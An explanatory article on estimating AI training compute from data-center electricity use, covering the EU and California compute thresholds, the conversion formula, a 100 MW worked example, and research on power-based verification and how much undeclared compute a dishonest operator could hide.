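# Estimating AI Training Compute from Data-Center Electricity Use

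## How an electricity reading becomes a range of FLOPs

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which specialized chips carry out in data centers. Each operation uses a little energy, so the electricity a data center consumes over a period limits how much computation its chips can have done in that time. Someone who also knows which chips the site holds, and roughly how busy the training software kept them, can estimate the number of operations from the kilowatt-hours used. These operations are counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs in a training run.

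Researchers disagree about how much an electricity reading can establish. Some use it to estimate training compute, some treat it as a weak constraint, and others would include it in a broader account of a site's chips and workloads. They all convert electricity to FLOPs the same way, and the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

### The legal thresholds

Outside estimates of training compute are useful mainly because two laws attach duties to it. The EU AI Act reserves its strictest rules for general-purpose models (models that can do a wide range of tasks, such as those behind chatbots) for those with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in that class once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. This threshold appears in *Article 51*, the European Commission's online text of the provision as of 27 July 2026, and the Commission can change it by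 delegated act, without a new law. An amendment to the Act that took effect the same day postponed several other duties, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

California's threshold is ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of such models must publish a transparency report with each release and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

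In both the EU and California, developers estimate their own training compute. A provider in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let the provider use any estimation method, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. California's SB 53 doesn't require transparency reports to include training compute, so outsiders mostly see whether a company behaves as though the law covers it. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027, and "external verifiability" is one of the review criteria.

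Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggest that a regulator could infer hardware hours from the energy a training run consumed and compare the resulting FLOP figure with the provider's own. Much of the documentation already exists because the AI Act requires providers to record both the computation and the known or estimated energy consumption of a model. The study acknowledges that if every number comes from the provider, the comparison can reveal inconsistencies but cannot expose a provider who falsifies all the numbers consistently. An electricity reading is therefore most useful when it comes from an independent source, such as the utility.

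### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which equipment uses energy, measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second. Energy is power multiplied by time, and electricity companies bill it in kilowatt-hours (kWh). One kilowatt-hour is the energy a 1,000-watt device uses in an hour, or 3.6 million joules. Larger units are more practical for data centers. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a million kilowatt-hours, or 3.6×10^12 joules.

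Power and energy are easy to confuse because news about data centers usually gives power, often the most a site could ever draw. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the electric power industry's research institute, warns that a data center with a peak capacity of 100 MW will probably not draw that much around the clock. Training compute depends on energy, which is the average power draw over the whole run times the length of the run. A site that averages 100 MW for 45 days uses the same energy as one that averages 50 MW for 90 days, and with the same chips working at the same efficiency, both would do the same amount of computation.

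### From the facility meter to the chip

A facility meter records all the electricity that enters a data center. Some of it runs the cooling system, and some is lost as heat in transformers and other power-conversion equipment. The rest is the IT load, the power that servers, storage and network equipment use. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total facility energy divided by IT energy, so it cannot be below 1. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling and losses add 0.2 kWh to every kilowatt-hour that the IT equipment uses. Dividing the meter reading by the PUE gives the energy that reached the IT equipment.

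Most of that energy goes to servers. An AI server holds several accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as NVIDIA's H100 GPU or Google's TPU. It also powers ordinary processors, memory, storage drives, network links and fans. The conversion therefore uses server power per accelerator, which is the power draw of the whole machine divided by the number of accelerators in it. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports a measured maximum of about 8.4 kW for a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, or 1.05 kW per H100. The same server's rated power, meaning the maximum sustained power the manufacturer specifies, is 10.2 kW. For a single chip, rated power is also called thermal design power, or TDP.

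Some of the energy that reaches the accelerator drives the arithmetic, some moves numbers between memory and the arithmetic units, and some keeps the chip switched on. (The Brookhaven server drew 1.86 kW while idle.) The energy per operation therefore varies with how much useful work the chip does while it draws power, and an estimate from electricity has to include a figure for that.

### Peak speed and utilization

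Every accelerator has a peak speed, the number of operations per second it could do if its arithmetic units were always busy. The peak depends on the precision of the format in which the chip stores and multiplies numbers. In BF16, a common 16-bit format for training, the H100's peak is 989 TFLOP/s, or 989×10^12 operations per second. Erben and colleagues note that each halving of the precision typically doubles the operations per second on the same hardware, so a peak speed means little without its format. The format also matters legally, because the European Commission's guidelines count all operations equally whatever their precision. A developer who trains in the 8-bit format FP8 could perform about twice as many countable operations as in BF16 for a similar amount of electricity.

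Training runs fall well short of their chips' peak speed because chips wait for data to arrive from memory and some calculations cannot begin until others finish. The usual measure of this shortfall is model FLOP utilization (MFU), which is model FLOPs per second divided by the chip's peak speed in the number format the run used. Model FLOPs are the operations the training algorithm requires, counted once each. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual MFU range for language models.

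One can calculate model FLOPs without knowing anything about the hardware. A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, by adjusting numbers called parameters. For each token, the software runs the model forward to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. It then runs backward to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The total is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, this rule gives 3.8×10^25 FLOPs, and a more detailed calculation in the same study gives 4.06×10^25, about 7% more. Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can therefore compare this estimate with the one from electricity.

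Chips often perform more operations than the algorithm requires. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and keeping them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recompute them later. Hardware operations are all the operations the chips execute, including these repeats. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) is hardware operations per second divided by peak speed. If the software repeats the entire forward pass, the chips execute about eight operations per parameter per token where the algorithm needs six, so an MFU of 40% corresponds to an HFU of about 53%.

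Comparisons with the EU threshold should use MFU, because under the Commission's guidelines providers need not count recomputation of this kind. An analyst who mistakenly used an HFU of 53% in the conversion would overstate the compute by a third. Monitoring software reports a third percentage, "GPU utilization", which usually means the share of time in which the chip had any work in progress. It averaged 93% while Latif and colleagues trained a language model on their server. That is compatible with an MFU of 40%, because a chip waiting for memory in the middle of a task still counts as busy.

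### The formula

Put together, the steps give:

FLOPs = (facility energy ÷ PUE ÷ server power per accelerator) × peak FLOP per second × MFU

The part in brackets is the accelerators' combined running time. Dividing facility energy by PUE gives IT energy, and dividing that by the power of one accelerator's share of a server gives the running time. With energy in kilowatt-hours and power in kilowatts, the result is in accelerator-hours, and multiplying by 3,600 converts it to accelerator-seconds. Multiplying by peak speed then gives the number of operations the chips could have done in that time, and multiplying by MFU gives the number that training actually used.

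The electricity method is a small variation on a standard method, which the Commission's guidelines call a hardware-based approach. That approach calculates training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the duration of use, peak speed and utilization. A developer takes the first two factors from its own logs. The electricity method replaces those logs with a meter reading and keeps the rest of the formula. In one of the guidelines' examples, a language model with a billion parameters took 370,000 hours of H100 time, which comes to 6.5×10^23 FLOPs at an assumed utilization of 50%. At 1.05 kW per H100 and a PUE of 1.2, those hours correspond to about 470 megawatt-hours at the facility meter, which a 100 MW site would use in less than five hours.

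The five inputs come from different places, and some are much easier for an outsider to get than others.

Facility energy comes from the site's own meter or from the utility that supplies it.

The PUE normally comes from the operator. If the operator doesn't publish it, an analyst can use an industry average. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, cites 1.14 for specialized AI facilities in the United States in 2023, compared with 1.43 for data centers in general.

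Server power per accelerator can come from a laboratory measurement such as the one at Brookhaven, or from the manufacturer's rated power if nobody has published a measurement.

The manufacturer's datasheet lists different peak speeds for different number formats. It also lists a separate peak for calculations in which the software sets half of the parameters to zero in a regular pattern, so the reader has to pick the right figure.

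Usually only the developer knows the MFU, so outsiders have to assume a value based on the range in published training runs or on what is typical for the hardware.

The PUE and the MFU generally come from the party whose claim the verifier is checking, or from someone close to it. The verifier can replace both with assumptions, but this widens the range of FLOPs.

The same method can also be used in reverse, to estimate power from the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates an AI cluster's peak power demand by multiplying the number of chips by their TDP, by 1.82 to account for the other equipment, and by the PUE. The H100 has a TDP of 700 W, so multiplying by 1.82 gives 1.27 kW per chip before PUE, the same as the server's rated 10.2 kW divided by eight. Rated power suits Epoch AI's purpose of finding the most a cluster might draw. But using it to convert energy to FLOPs gives too low an estimate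 if accelerators draw less than their rating, because the same energy would have run more accelerators, or run them for longer.

### A site that averages 100 MW for 90 days

Suppose a data center full of H100s draws an average of 100 MW for 90 days, which is realistic for a large training run in 2025. In August of that year, EPRI estimated that the largest runs each needed about 100 to 150 MW of peak capacity and lasted more than 100 days. It projected that they would need 1,000 to 2,000 MW each by 2028. A site would need somewhat more than 100 MW of peak capacity to average 100 MW.

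The calculation below assumes a PUE of 1.2, server power of 1.05 kW per H100, BF16 training and an MFU of 40%.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facility energy | 100 MW × 90 days × 24 hours | 216 GWh, or 7.8×10^14 joules |
| IT energy | 216 GWh ÷ 1.2 | 180 GWh |
| Accelerator time | 180 GWh ÷ 1.05 kW | 171 million H100-hours, or 6.2×10^11 seconds |
| Operations at peak speed | accelerator time × 989×10^12 per second | 6.1×10^26 FLOPs |
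| Training compute | 6.1×10^26 × 0.40 | 2.4×10^26 FLOPs |

The accelerator time corresponds to about 79,000 H100s running day and night. The result is 24 times the EU threshold and 2.4 times California's. It is a little over half of the roughly 4×10^26 FLOPs that EPRI gives for xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025.

Dividing the energy by the estimated number of FLOPs gives about 3.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per model FLOP. A server share of 1.05 kW at full speed would use about 1.1 picojoules per operation. At 40% utilization, each useful operation takes two and a half times as much, about 2.7 picojoules, and cooling and conversion losses bring the total to about 3.2. On the same assumptions, the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOPs takes about 8.8 GWh at the meter, and the Californian threshold of 10^26 takes about 88 GWh. The example site would pass the EU threshold on its fourth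 day and the Californian one in its sixth week.

MFU is the input outsiders know least about. An MFU of 30% would lower the estimate to 1.8×10^26 FLOPs, and 50% would raise it to 3.1×10^26. Either change moves the estimate by a quarter, which is close to the 30% margin that the EU allows providers. The full interval for this site, with every input uncertain at once, is considerably wider. The comparison with the thresholds is more robust than the estimate. With the other inputs held fixed, MFU would have to drop to about 16% before the estimate fell below 10^26 FLOPs.

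Two simplifications raise the figure of 2.4×10^26. The first is that the calculation assumes servers use the entire IT load. The Brookhaven measurement covers only the equipment inside one server, but a real cluster also powers network switches and separate storage machines. Each percent of the IT load that goes to them lowers the result by one percent.

The second is potentially much larger. The example assumes that the whole site worked on a single training run for all 90 days, but actual sites may also serve users of finished models, run tests and train smaller models, and the meter records the total. The EU guidelines let a provider leave out evaluations and experiments whose results it discards, but they count the computation used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, which may have happened in another building months earlier. If the run used only half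 of the site's electricity, the estimate drops to 1.2×10^26 FLOPs. If it used a quarter, the estimate drops to 0.6×10^26, which is below California's threshold but still six times the EU's. If a run was spread over several sites, a reading from one site would lead to an underestimate, since its meter would record only part of the run's energy.

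## The view that power readings can estimate training compute

The 100 MW example needed assumptions about chip power, utilization and one run's share of the site. Researchers who want to estimate training compute from electricity think a verifier can replace many of these assumptions with measurements. They also consider electricity better evidence than the alternatives, because an operator cannot compute without it and cannot easily falsify a meter that someone else owns.

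### Why electricity is a promising signal

A chip does arithmetic by switching transistors, and every switch uses some energy, whatever software is running. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) therefore consider power more directly linked to computation than other physical signals such as heat or sound.

Measurements of ordinary training support the link between power and compute. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) describes a statistical model that predicts a server's power draw from the number of FLOPs it performs, with a mean error of 11.5%. Predictions based on rated power were off by 27% to 37%. A verifier would need to do the reverse and estimate FLOPs from power, but the model's accuracy is evidence that the two are related.

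A verifier could instead read the chips' own activity counters, but those readings pass through hardware and software that the operator controls. Kimpson and colleagues point out that trustworthy counters would need tamper-resistant circuits and verified firmware that do not yet exist. A separate meter on the power feed avoids this problem because the verifier can own it and secure it against tampering. The verifier can also add it to a data center that is already running.

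Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a sensor of this kind. He clamped a current probe to the power supply of an NVIDIA H200, a data-center GPU, and recorded 23.4 hours of activity without relying on software on the chip. The recordings were detailed enough to tell kinds of work apart, but they did not yield a FLOP count because the probe had no voltage channel and so could not measure power.

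Electricity readings can also spare developers from showing outsiders their code, training data or model weights (the values of the model's parameters), because a total in kilowatt-hours contains none of these. A detailed trace might reveal more. Kimpson and colleagues cite studies in which observers worked out a model's architecture from a GPU's magnetic emissions or from power and energy counters on the machine itself. The risk to secrets therefore depends on where the meter sits and how often it takes a reading. A monthly total from the grid connection reveals very little about a model, whereas the H200 probe took about 200,000 samples a second from a single GPU.

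### Monitoring from outside a country

If the meter need not belong to the operator, a foreign government might be able to take readings without permission. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list energy monitoring among five "national technical means", an arms-control term for methods a state can use without the other side's approval. The monitoring could be passive, using grid data obtained through espionage, or active, using devices that measure activity on the grid. They argue that a state with a reasonably accurate figure for the energy reaching a data center could estimate the number of FLOPs completed there and judge whether the site was larger than an agreement allowed.

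Proponents of this view think coarse power readings may reveal only large violations, and that catching a smaller violation or an individual unauthorized training run may take more precise monitoring. They cite a precedent from economics, in which researchers compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suggested that the growth figures were exaggerated.

During the Cold War, the CIA did something closer to data-center monitoring when it estimated the electricity supply of a Soviet uranium enrichment plant. *The Decryption of a Picture*, a declassified article by Lowenhaupt, describes the work. In 1958 the agency examined a Soviet magazine's photograph of the control room of the Urals power grid. Censors had taped over the names and meters on the wall diagram. Charles Reeves, who had once controlled the flow of electricity around Boston, matched the diagram to press reports,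 technical journals and aerial photographs of power lines. By April 1959 he had concluded that the plant, at Verkh Neyvinsk, received 1,000 MW, give or take 15%. Photographs from a U-2 spy plane later showed that his figure was only about 10% too high.

The agency wanted the figure because a plant's output of fissile material is proportional to the power it consumes. Reeves's success shows that outsiders can estimate the electricity supply of a large secret site quite accurately. The U-2 photographs confirmed the power estimate but not the amount of uranium. Converting power to output is harder for a data center than for an enrichment plant because the ratio between them changes with the chips and the software.

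Access to electricity records is another obstacle. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, classify power monitoring as requiring a utility's cooperation, since it involves searching customers' records for a high load that barely changes between day and night. Energy monitoring therefore fits Wasil and colleagues' label of "unilateral" only when a state can steal those records or place its own sensors.

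How much such a search could find depends on the site's size. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's figures with the assumptions of the 100 MW example. An H100-equivalent is the computing performance of one H100.

| Site size | Continuous power | Time to reach 10^25 FLOPs | Comparable electricity users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | about 10 MW | 37 days | 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide |
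| 1,000 H100-equivalents | about 1 MW | 1 year | 1,325 to 30,000 data centers worldwide |
| 100 H100-equivalents | about 100 kW | 10 years | millions of mid-size commercial customers |

A 10 MW site would need about a year to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, so a single site that reaches it much faster has to be larger and easier to find. The method's main weakness is that a run could be spread over many small sites, each of which looks like an ordinary customer. Even a large, steady load might not come from AI training, because cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and some factories also draw power around the clock.

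*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests starting with the visible equipment of the power grid. Public satellite images already show the transmission lines that feed aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which need about as much power as a large data center. Inspectors could then visit any site with unexplained power use. The draft raises the possibility of inspecting every aluminum smelter to make sure nobody has converted one into a secret data center.

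Satellite images can also support a rough estimate of a site's size without any electricity records. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers count the cooling units and fans outside a building, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use that to estimate the site's IT power and number of chips. They expect their IT power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. This method only estimates capacity, because cooling equipment looks much the same whether the chips inside are busy or idle. Electricity data would show how much of that capacity the operator used. Together, these methods could let a state find a large AI site abroad and roughly estimate its total computation, but not how much of that computation went into any one model.

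### An estimator calibrated on two GPUs

A verifier with access to the site can aim for a more precise number if there is a reliable figure for the energy each operation takes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes multiplying the chips' measured power by their energy efficiency, but warns that the efficiency is not straightforward to determine. It depends on factors such as temperature, cooling and wear. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also says it is unclear how closely power follows hardware FLOP utilization.

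One solution is calibration, in which the verifier runs training jobs with known FLOP counts, measures the energy they use and applies the resulting ratio to other jobs. In 2026 a researcher tested this on a workstation with two NVIDIA V100s, data-center GPUs several generations old, connected by NVIDIA's fast NVLink interconnect. The researcher acted as a verifier who could read signals from the system but not see the training code.

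The workloads simulated language-model training. A script trained a transformer, the standard design for language models, on randomly generated tokens. Each GPU held a full copy of the model, and after every step the two GPUs averaged the changes they had calculated for the parameters. The script ran 91 configurations, which differed in model width and depth, sequence length, the number of sequences per step and several other settings. The researcher kept the 88 that averaged above 80% GPU utilization, reasoning that real developers keep expensive chips busy, and ran each ten times.

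The researcher got the true FLOP counts from a counter built into PyTorch, the software library that ran the training. The counter records the size of each matrix the program multiplies. Multiplying an m×k matrix by a k×n matrix takes about 2×m×k×n operations, so the sizes are enough to calculate the total in model FLOPs.

The estimator used three signals. Twice a second, a sensor on each GPU board reported its power draw. The system also reported how much of the time each GPU's memory interface was active, and how many bytes crossed the connection between the GPUs. The first version combined them in a linear formula:

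FLOPs = (net energy − memory energy − interconnect energy − overhead energy) ÷ energy per FLOP

Net energy is what the boards used beyond their idle draw. Memory energy and interconnect energy are each the number of terabytes moved times the energy used per terabyte. Overhead energy is a constant power times the length of the job. Subtracting these three from net energy should leave the energy that went into arithmetic, and dividing that by the energy per FLOP gives the estimate. In the 100 MW example, the energy per FLOP depended partly on an assumed MFU. Here the researcher estimated it, along with the overhead power and the energy per terabyte, by fitting the formula to jobs with known FLOP counts.

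The researcher calibrated the estimator on a random two thirds of the configurations, tested it on the other third, and repeated this with 200 different splits. The median error was 15.1% with all three signals and 12.9% with power alone.

The error was still 15.1% when only the interconnect signal was removed, so the memory signal seems to have made the estimates worse. The experiment did not establish why, but the memory measurement was crude. It recorded how often the memory interface was active, not how much data passed through it, and the estimator converted this into terabytes using the memory's maximum bandwidth. In jobs that keep a GPU busy, memory traffic also tends to rise with computation, so the fitted energy per FLOP would already include much of the energy normally used to move data. A separate memory term then adds little information and can fit quirks of the calibration jobs,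 which makes predictions for new jobs worse.

A small neural network that used all three signals, the ratios between them, and the length of the job reduced the median error to 10.4%. It reached the same figure whether it estimated FLOPs directly or corrected the power-only estimate. The researcher did not test a neural network on power alone, so it is unclear whether the extra signals helped. The network may have done better because it could fit curves, while the formula could fit only straight lines.

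These typical errors are well within the 30% margin the European Commission allows providers. But the median error was 10.4%, so half the configurations had larger errors, and the three-signal formula was off by more than 20% on many of them.

The researcher's earlier pilot, on a single-board computer with a small GPU and a maximum power draw of 25 W (the Jetson Orin Nano), had been more accurate. Of 26 configurations, 21 passed the same utilization test, and the researcher repeatedly calibrated the estimator on 14 of them and tested it on the other 7. The mean error was 4.5%, although 59% of these splits included at least one job with an error above 10%. The V100 figures are medians, and a few large errors usually pull a mean above the median, so the real gap in accuracy is probably larger than these figures suggest. The pilot's accuracy did not carry over to data-center chips. The researcher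 suspects that sharing a job between two GPUs produces patterns that a linear formula misses, but the V100 test also covered four times as many configurations.

When the researcher altered the V100 workloads to mislead the estimator, the median error rose to about 25%. The worst estimate was 41% too low, an error that would make a run of 1.7×10^26 FLOPs look like one of 10^26.

### From a workstation to a data center

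The V100 results are good evidence that power tracks computation when the verifier knows the chips and the general kind of work. They are much weaker evidence about a facility meter. The power readings came from sensors on the GPU boards through NVIDIA's software, and the operator would control both in a real inspection. The readings also excluded the CPUs, storage and cooling, which a facility meter includes. The experiment therefore tested the approach's accuracy without the independence from the operator that makes it attractive. Kimpson's H200 probe had that independence but did not produce an estimate of FLOPs.

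The scale also differs, from two GPUs in one machine to about 79,000 H100s at the example site in the previous section. In a cluster of that size, some chips sit idle while they wait for others or for repairs, and they draw power the whole time. Measurements from two GPUs are little help in estimating how much energy those idle chips use. The calibration would not transfer either, because each type of chip needs its own.

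Random tokens are a smaller problem. They don't change the number of operations, but they could change the energy per operation, because the number of transistors that switch depends partly on the values the chip is multiplying, as Kimpson and colleagues explain. More important, every test job came from the same script as the calibration jobs and used the same 16-bit number format. A developer that uses an unusual model design or trains in FP8 could have a quite different energy per FLOP. A cooperative operator could address this by running sample jobs on its own cluster while the verifier watches the meter. A state that monitors a foreign site from outside can't arrange sample jobs, so it must go back to assuming a utilization.

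The researcher designed both the estimator and the attempts to mislead it, and acknowledges this as a limitation. Knowing how the estimator worked may have made those attempts more effective than an outsider's. But a determined operator would have more time and expertise, and might find methods that one person missed. Kimpson and colleagues note that existing models of how workloads affect power come largely from cooperative conditions, and they find that power readings alone leave a lot of compute unaccounted for when the operator is hiding work.

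The researcher would use the estimator as one of several checks on a training run. The researcher thinks the next test should use more GPUs of a newer type, and clusters now dedicated to verification research could host it. Since power alone outperformed the three-signal formula, the only physical sensors such a test needs might be power meters.

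## The view that power alone leaves much compute unaccounted for

The V100 estimator worked because its test jobs resembled the jobs the researcher had calibrated it on. Kimpson and colleagues drop that condition and ask how much computation a dishonest operator could run on top of its declared work before the electricity reading looked suspicious. They conclude that this extra computation could exceed the machine's entire capacity in the declared number format, so a power reading alone constrains compute only weakly.

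Mauricio Baker, one of the three authors, was also the first author of *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. That report suggested dealing with a chip's unknown energy efficiency by assuming that the user wants as many useful operations per second as possible. This assumption roughly fits an honest developer with expensive chips, but it may not fit an operator with something to hide.

In the 2026 analysis, the operator declares how many operations it ran and in which number format. The verifier has an error-free meter that the operator cannot tamper with. The verifier also assumes that the declared work really ran, which a power meter can't confirm and needs a separate check. The operator controls everything else, including the data, the clock speed and what the machine does when idle. The count covers hardware operations, including repeated ones, because those use energy too. An 8-bit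 integer operation counts the same as a 32-bit floating-point one.

The analysis covers only the amount of computation. Kimpson's H200 study and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examine the kind of work being done.

### Why different workloads give the same reading

The starting point is a formula for the power a machine draws:

P = rF + P0

P is the power in watts, F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy per operation in joules. P0 is the overhead, meaning all the power that doesn't depend on the operations, such as leakage current in the chip, cooling and idle draw. The verifier knows only P.

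Suppose a GPU draws 300 W, of which 100 W is overhead. The other 200 W could power 100 trillion operations per second at 2 picojoules (pJ) each, or 200 trillion at 1 pJ each. The meter reads 300 W in both cases, so a more accurate one wouldn't tell them apart.

The energy per operation can vary this much because of how chips work. A chip computes by charging and discharging the tiny electrical capacitance of its transistors and wires, which gives:

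r = α × (C ÷ N) × V²

C is the total capacitance of the logic, α is the share of it that switches in one clock cycle, N is the number of operations the chip completes per cycle, and V is the supply voltage. The operator can influence every factor. With a wider number format, the chip uses more circuitry and completes fewer operations per cycle. The values in the calculation affect α, because circuits whose inputs stay the same barely switch. Fetching data from distant memory charges more wires than fetching it from nearby memory. A faster clock needs a higher voltage, but the clock speed itself doesn't appear in the formula, because at a fixed voltage a chip that runs twice as fast does twice as many operations for twice the switching power.

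Predicting energy from a known workload is much easier than inferring the workload from energy. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) predicted the energy of training and inference runs on NVIDIA A100s, the data-center GPUs one generation before the H100, with average errors of 3.0% to 6.8%. It counted each type of operation and memory access and multiplied each count by the energy that type uses. A verifier has only the total energy, which many different combinations of counts and energy per operation could produce.

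### The two limits on undeclared work

Kimpson and colleagues define the unaccounted compute, β, as the most undeclared computation that a power reading cannot rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do over the same period at peak speed in the declared number format. If β is 0.5, the operator might have hidden computation equal to up to half of that peak amount.

Their formula for β needs seven quantities:

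- h is the declared utilization, which is the declared operations as a fraction of that same peak capacity. It corresponds to HFU averaged over the period.
- F_peak is the machine's peak speed in the declared format.
- r_high and r_low are the most and the least energy per operation that the declared work could have used.
- r_hidden is the least energy that one undeclared operation could add.
- ΔP0 is the difference between the highest and lowest possible overhead.
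- γ (gamma) is the peak speed in the format of the undeclared work, divided by F_peak.

Energy sets one limit. The declared work runs at an average of h × F_peak operations per second. An honest operator might have run it with energy-hungry data and high overhead, so the verifier has to accept any reading up to that level. A dishonest operator could run the same work as cheaply as possible with the lowest overhead. The spare power between the two cases is h × F_peak × (r_high − r_low) + ΔP0, and the operator could spend all of it on undeclared operations without the reading looking too high. Dividing the spare power by r_hidden gives undeclared operations per second, and dividing again by F_peak expresses them as a fraction of the machine's capacity:

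energy limit = [h × (r_high − r_low) + ΔP0 ÷ F_peak] ÷ r_hidden

The verifier only has to worry about readings that are too high, because undeclared work can add energy but never remove it.

Machine time sets the other limit. Even at peak speed, the declared work occupies a fraction h of the period, so at most 1 − h is left for anything else. In a faster number format, the machine can do γ times as many operations in that time:

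time limit = (1 − h) × γ

Undeclared work has to satisfy both limits, so β is the smaller of the two.

The worst case occurs at partial utilization because, as declared work increases, the energy limit on extra work rises while the time limit falls. A machine with little declared work has plenty of free time, but its electricity use should be low, so extra work soon shows up in the reading. When a machine has a lot of declared work, its expected electricity use is large and uncertain enough to hide extra operations, but it has hardly any time to run them. β is highest where the two limits cross and falls to zero at full utilization.

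### Energy per operation on an A100

To put numbers into the formula, Kimpson and colleagues measured a single A100 GPU as it multiplied matrices, the main operation in training language models. They calculated the number of operations from the matrix sizes and read the energy use from the GPU's built-in counter. They tested all 60 combinations of five number formats, two data locations and six kinds of values, from all zeros to a pattern that flips every bit from one number to the next.

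Zeros in the 8-bit integer format INT8 used the least energy of any combination, 0.786 pJ per operation. The bit-flipping pattern in the 32-bit format FP32 used the most, 19.5 pJ, or almost 25 times as much. The researchers then varied one factor at a time and took the median ratio between its highest-energy and lowest-energy settings.

| Factor | Effect on energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Number format, FP32 to INT8 | 13.5 times |
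| Values in the matrices | 1.88 times |
| Location of the data | 1.04 times |
| Supply voltage | about 1.5 times (assumed) |

The three measured factors multiply to 26.5, close to the 24.8-fold difference between the two extremes, so they seem to act mostly independently.

Baseline power accounts for part of the large effect of number format. The measurements divide total energy by total operations, so the energy per operation includes a share of what the GPU would use even when idle. FP32 work runs on the A100's general-purpose arithmetic units, which have a sixteenth of the FP16 peak speed, so the 60 to 100 W of idle power adds 3 to 5 pJ to every operation. A verifier who can confirm the number format avoids most of this variation. Within FP16, energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ, a factor of two.

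An earlier experiment at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory supports the figure for matrix values. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, multiplied 64-bit matrices of the same size on an A100. The GPU drew about 239 W when all the elements of each matrix were the same and 398 W when they were random, even though the random case ran 4% slower. The random case therefore used about 21 pJ per operation, 1.7 times the roughly 12 pJ used when the elements were the same. They found that power depends less on the values themselves than on how much they change from one row or column to the next.

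The effect is not limited to the A100. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes experiments by Gregersen and colleagues in which changing the matrix values changed a GPU's power draw by almost 40%. They ran most of the tests on an A100 and repeated some on an H100, a V100 and an RTX 6000.

Data location would probably have a larger effect in other kinds of work. A large matrix multiplication uses each number many times after fetching it, which spreads the energy of the fetch over many operations. Karfakis and colleagues use about 105 pJ for fetching one byte from the A100's main memory and 0.70 pJ for one FP16 operation in its matrix units, so fetching a byte takes about as much energy as 150 operations. A model generating text for a few users at a time does little arithmetic for each byte it fetches, and Kimpson and colleagues expect the factor to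 be much larger for that kind of workload.

They could not measure the effect of voltage because the cluster didn't let them set the GPU's clock, which stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz throughout the tests. Their factor of 1.5 assumes that voltage can vary by about 10% in either direction. Since energy scales with the square of the voltage, the ratio of highest to lowest energy is (1.1 ÷ 0.9)², or about 1.5.

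The formula also includes the overhead, so the researchers measured the GPU's power draw with no declared work running. It ranged from 62.9 W when the GPU was cold, before any program had started using it, to 96.2 W immediately after heavy work. They allowed for a 5% meter error at both ends, which gives an overhead band 41.2 W wide.

The last quantity is the extra energy an undeclared operation adds. It excludes the baseline power, which the GPU draws whether or not the extra work runs. When the researchers added increasing numbers of operations on zeros to a fixed workload, total energy rose by 0.53 pJ per INT8 operation and 0.77 pJ per FP16 operation. They used the lower ends of the confidence intervals, 0.51 and 0.76 pJ, in the formula to avoid understating the hidden work.

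### The bound for a meter and a known number format

The main result assumes that the declared work runs in FP16 and that the verifier has confirmed this. It also assumes that the undeclared work runs in INT8, where an A100's peak is 624 trillion operations per second, twice its FP16 peak of 312 trillion. With these figures, the two limits cross at a declared utilization of 0.42, and β is 1.16.

At a utilization of 0.42, the declared work averages 131 trillion operations per second. Each operation could use between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ, so the power for this work could vary by about 143 W. The overhead could vary by another 41 W, for a total of 184 W, almost half of the GPU's 400 W rated power. At 0.51 pJ per operation, 184 W is enough for about 361 trillion undeclared operations per second, which is 1.16 times the FP16 peak. The GPU could average almost exactly that rate by running at its INT8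 peak for the 58% of the time not used by the declared work.

β can exceed 1 because the hidden operations may run in a faster format than the declared ones. In this worst case the undeclared work is about 2.8 times the declared work. The next table applies the same formula at other utilizations.

| Declared utilization (h) | Energy limit | Time limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
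| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.00 | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

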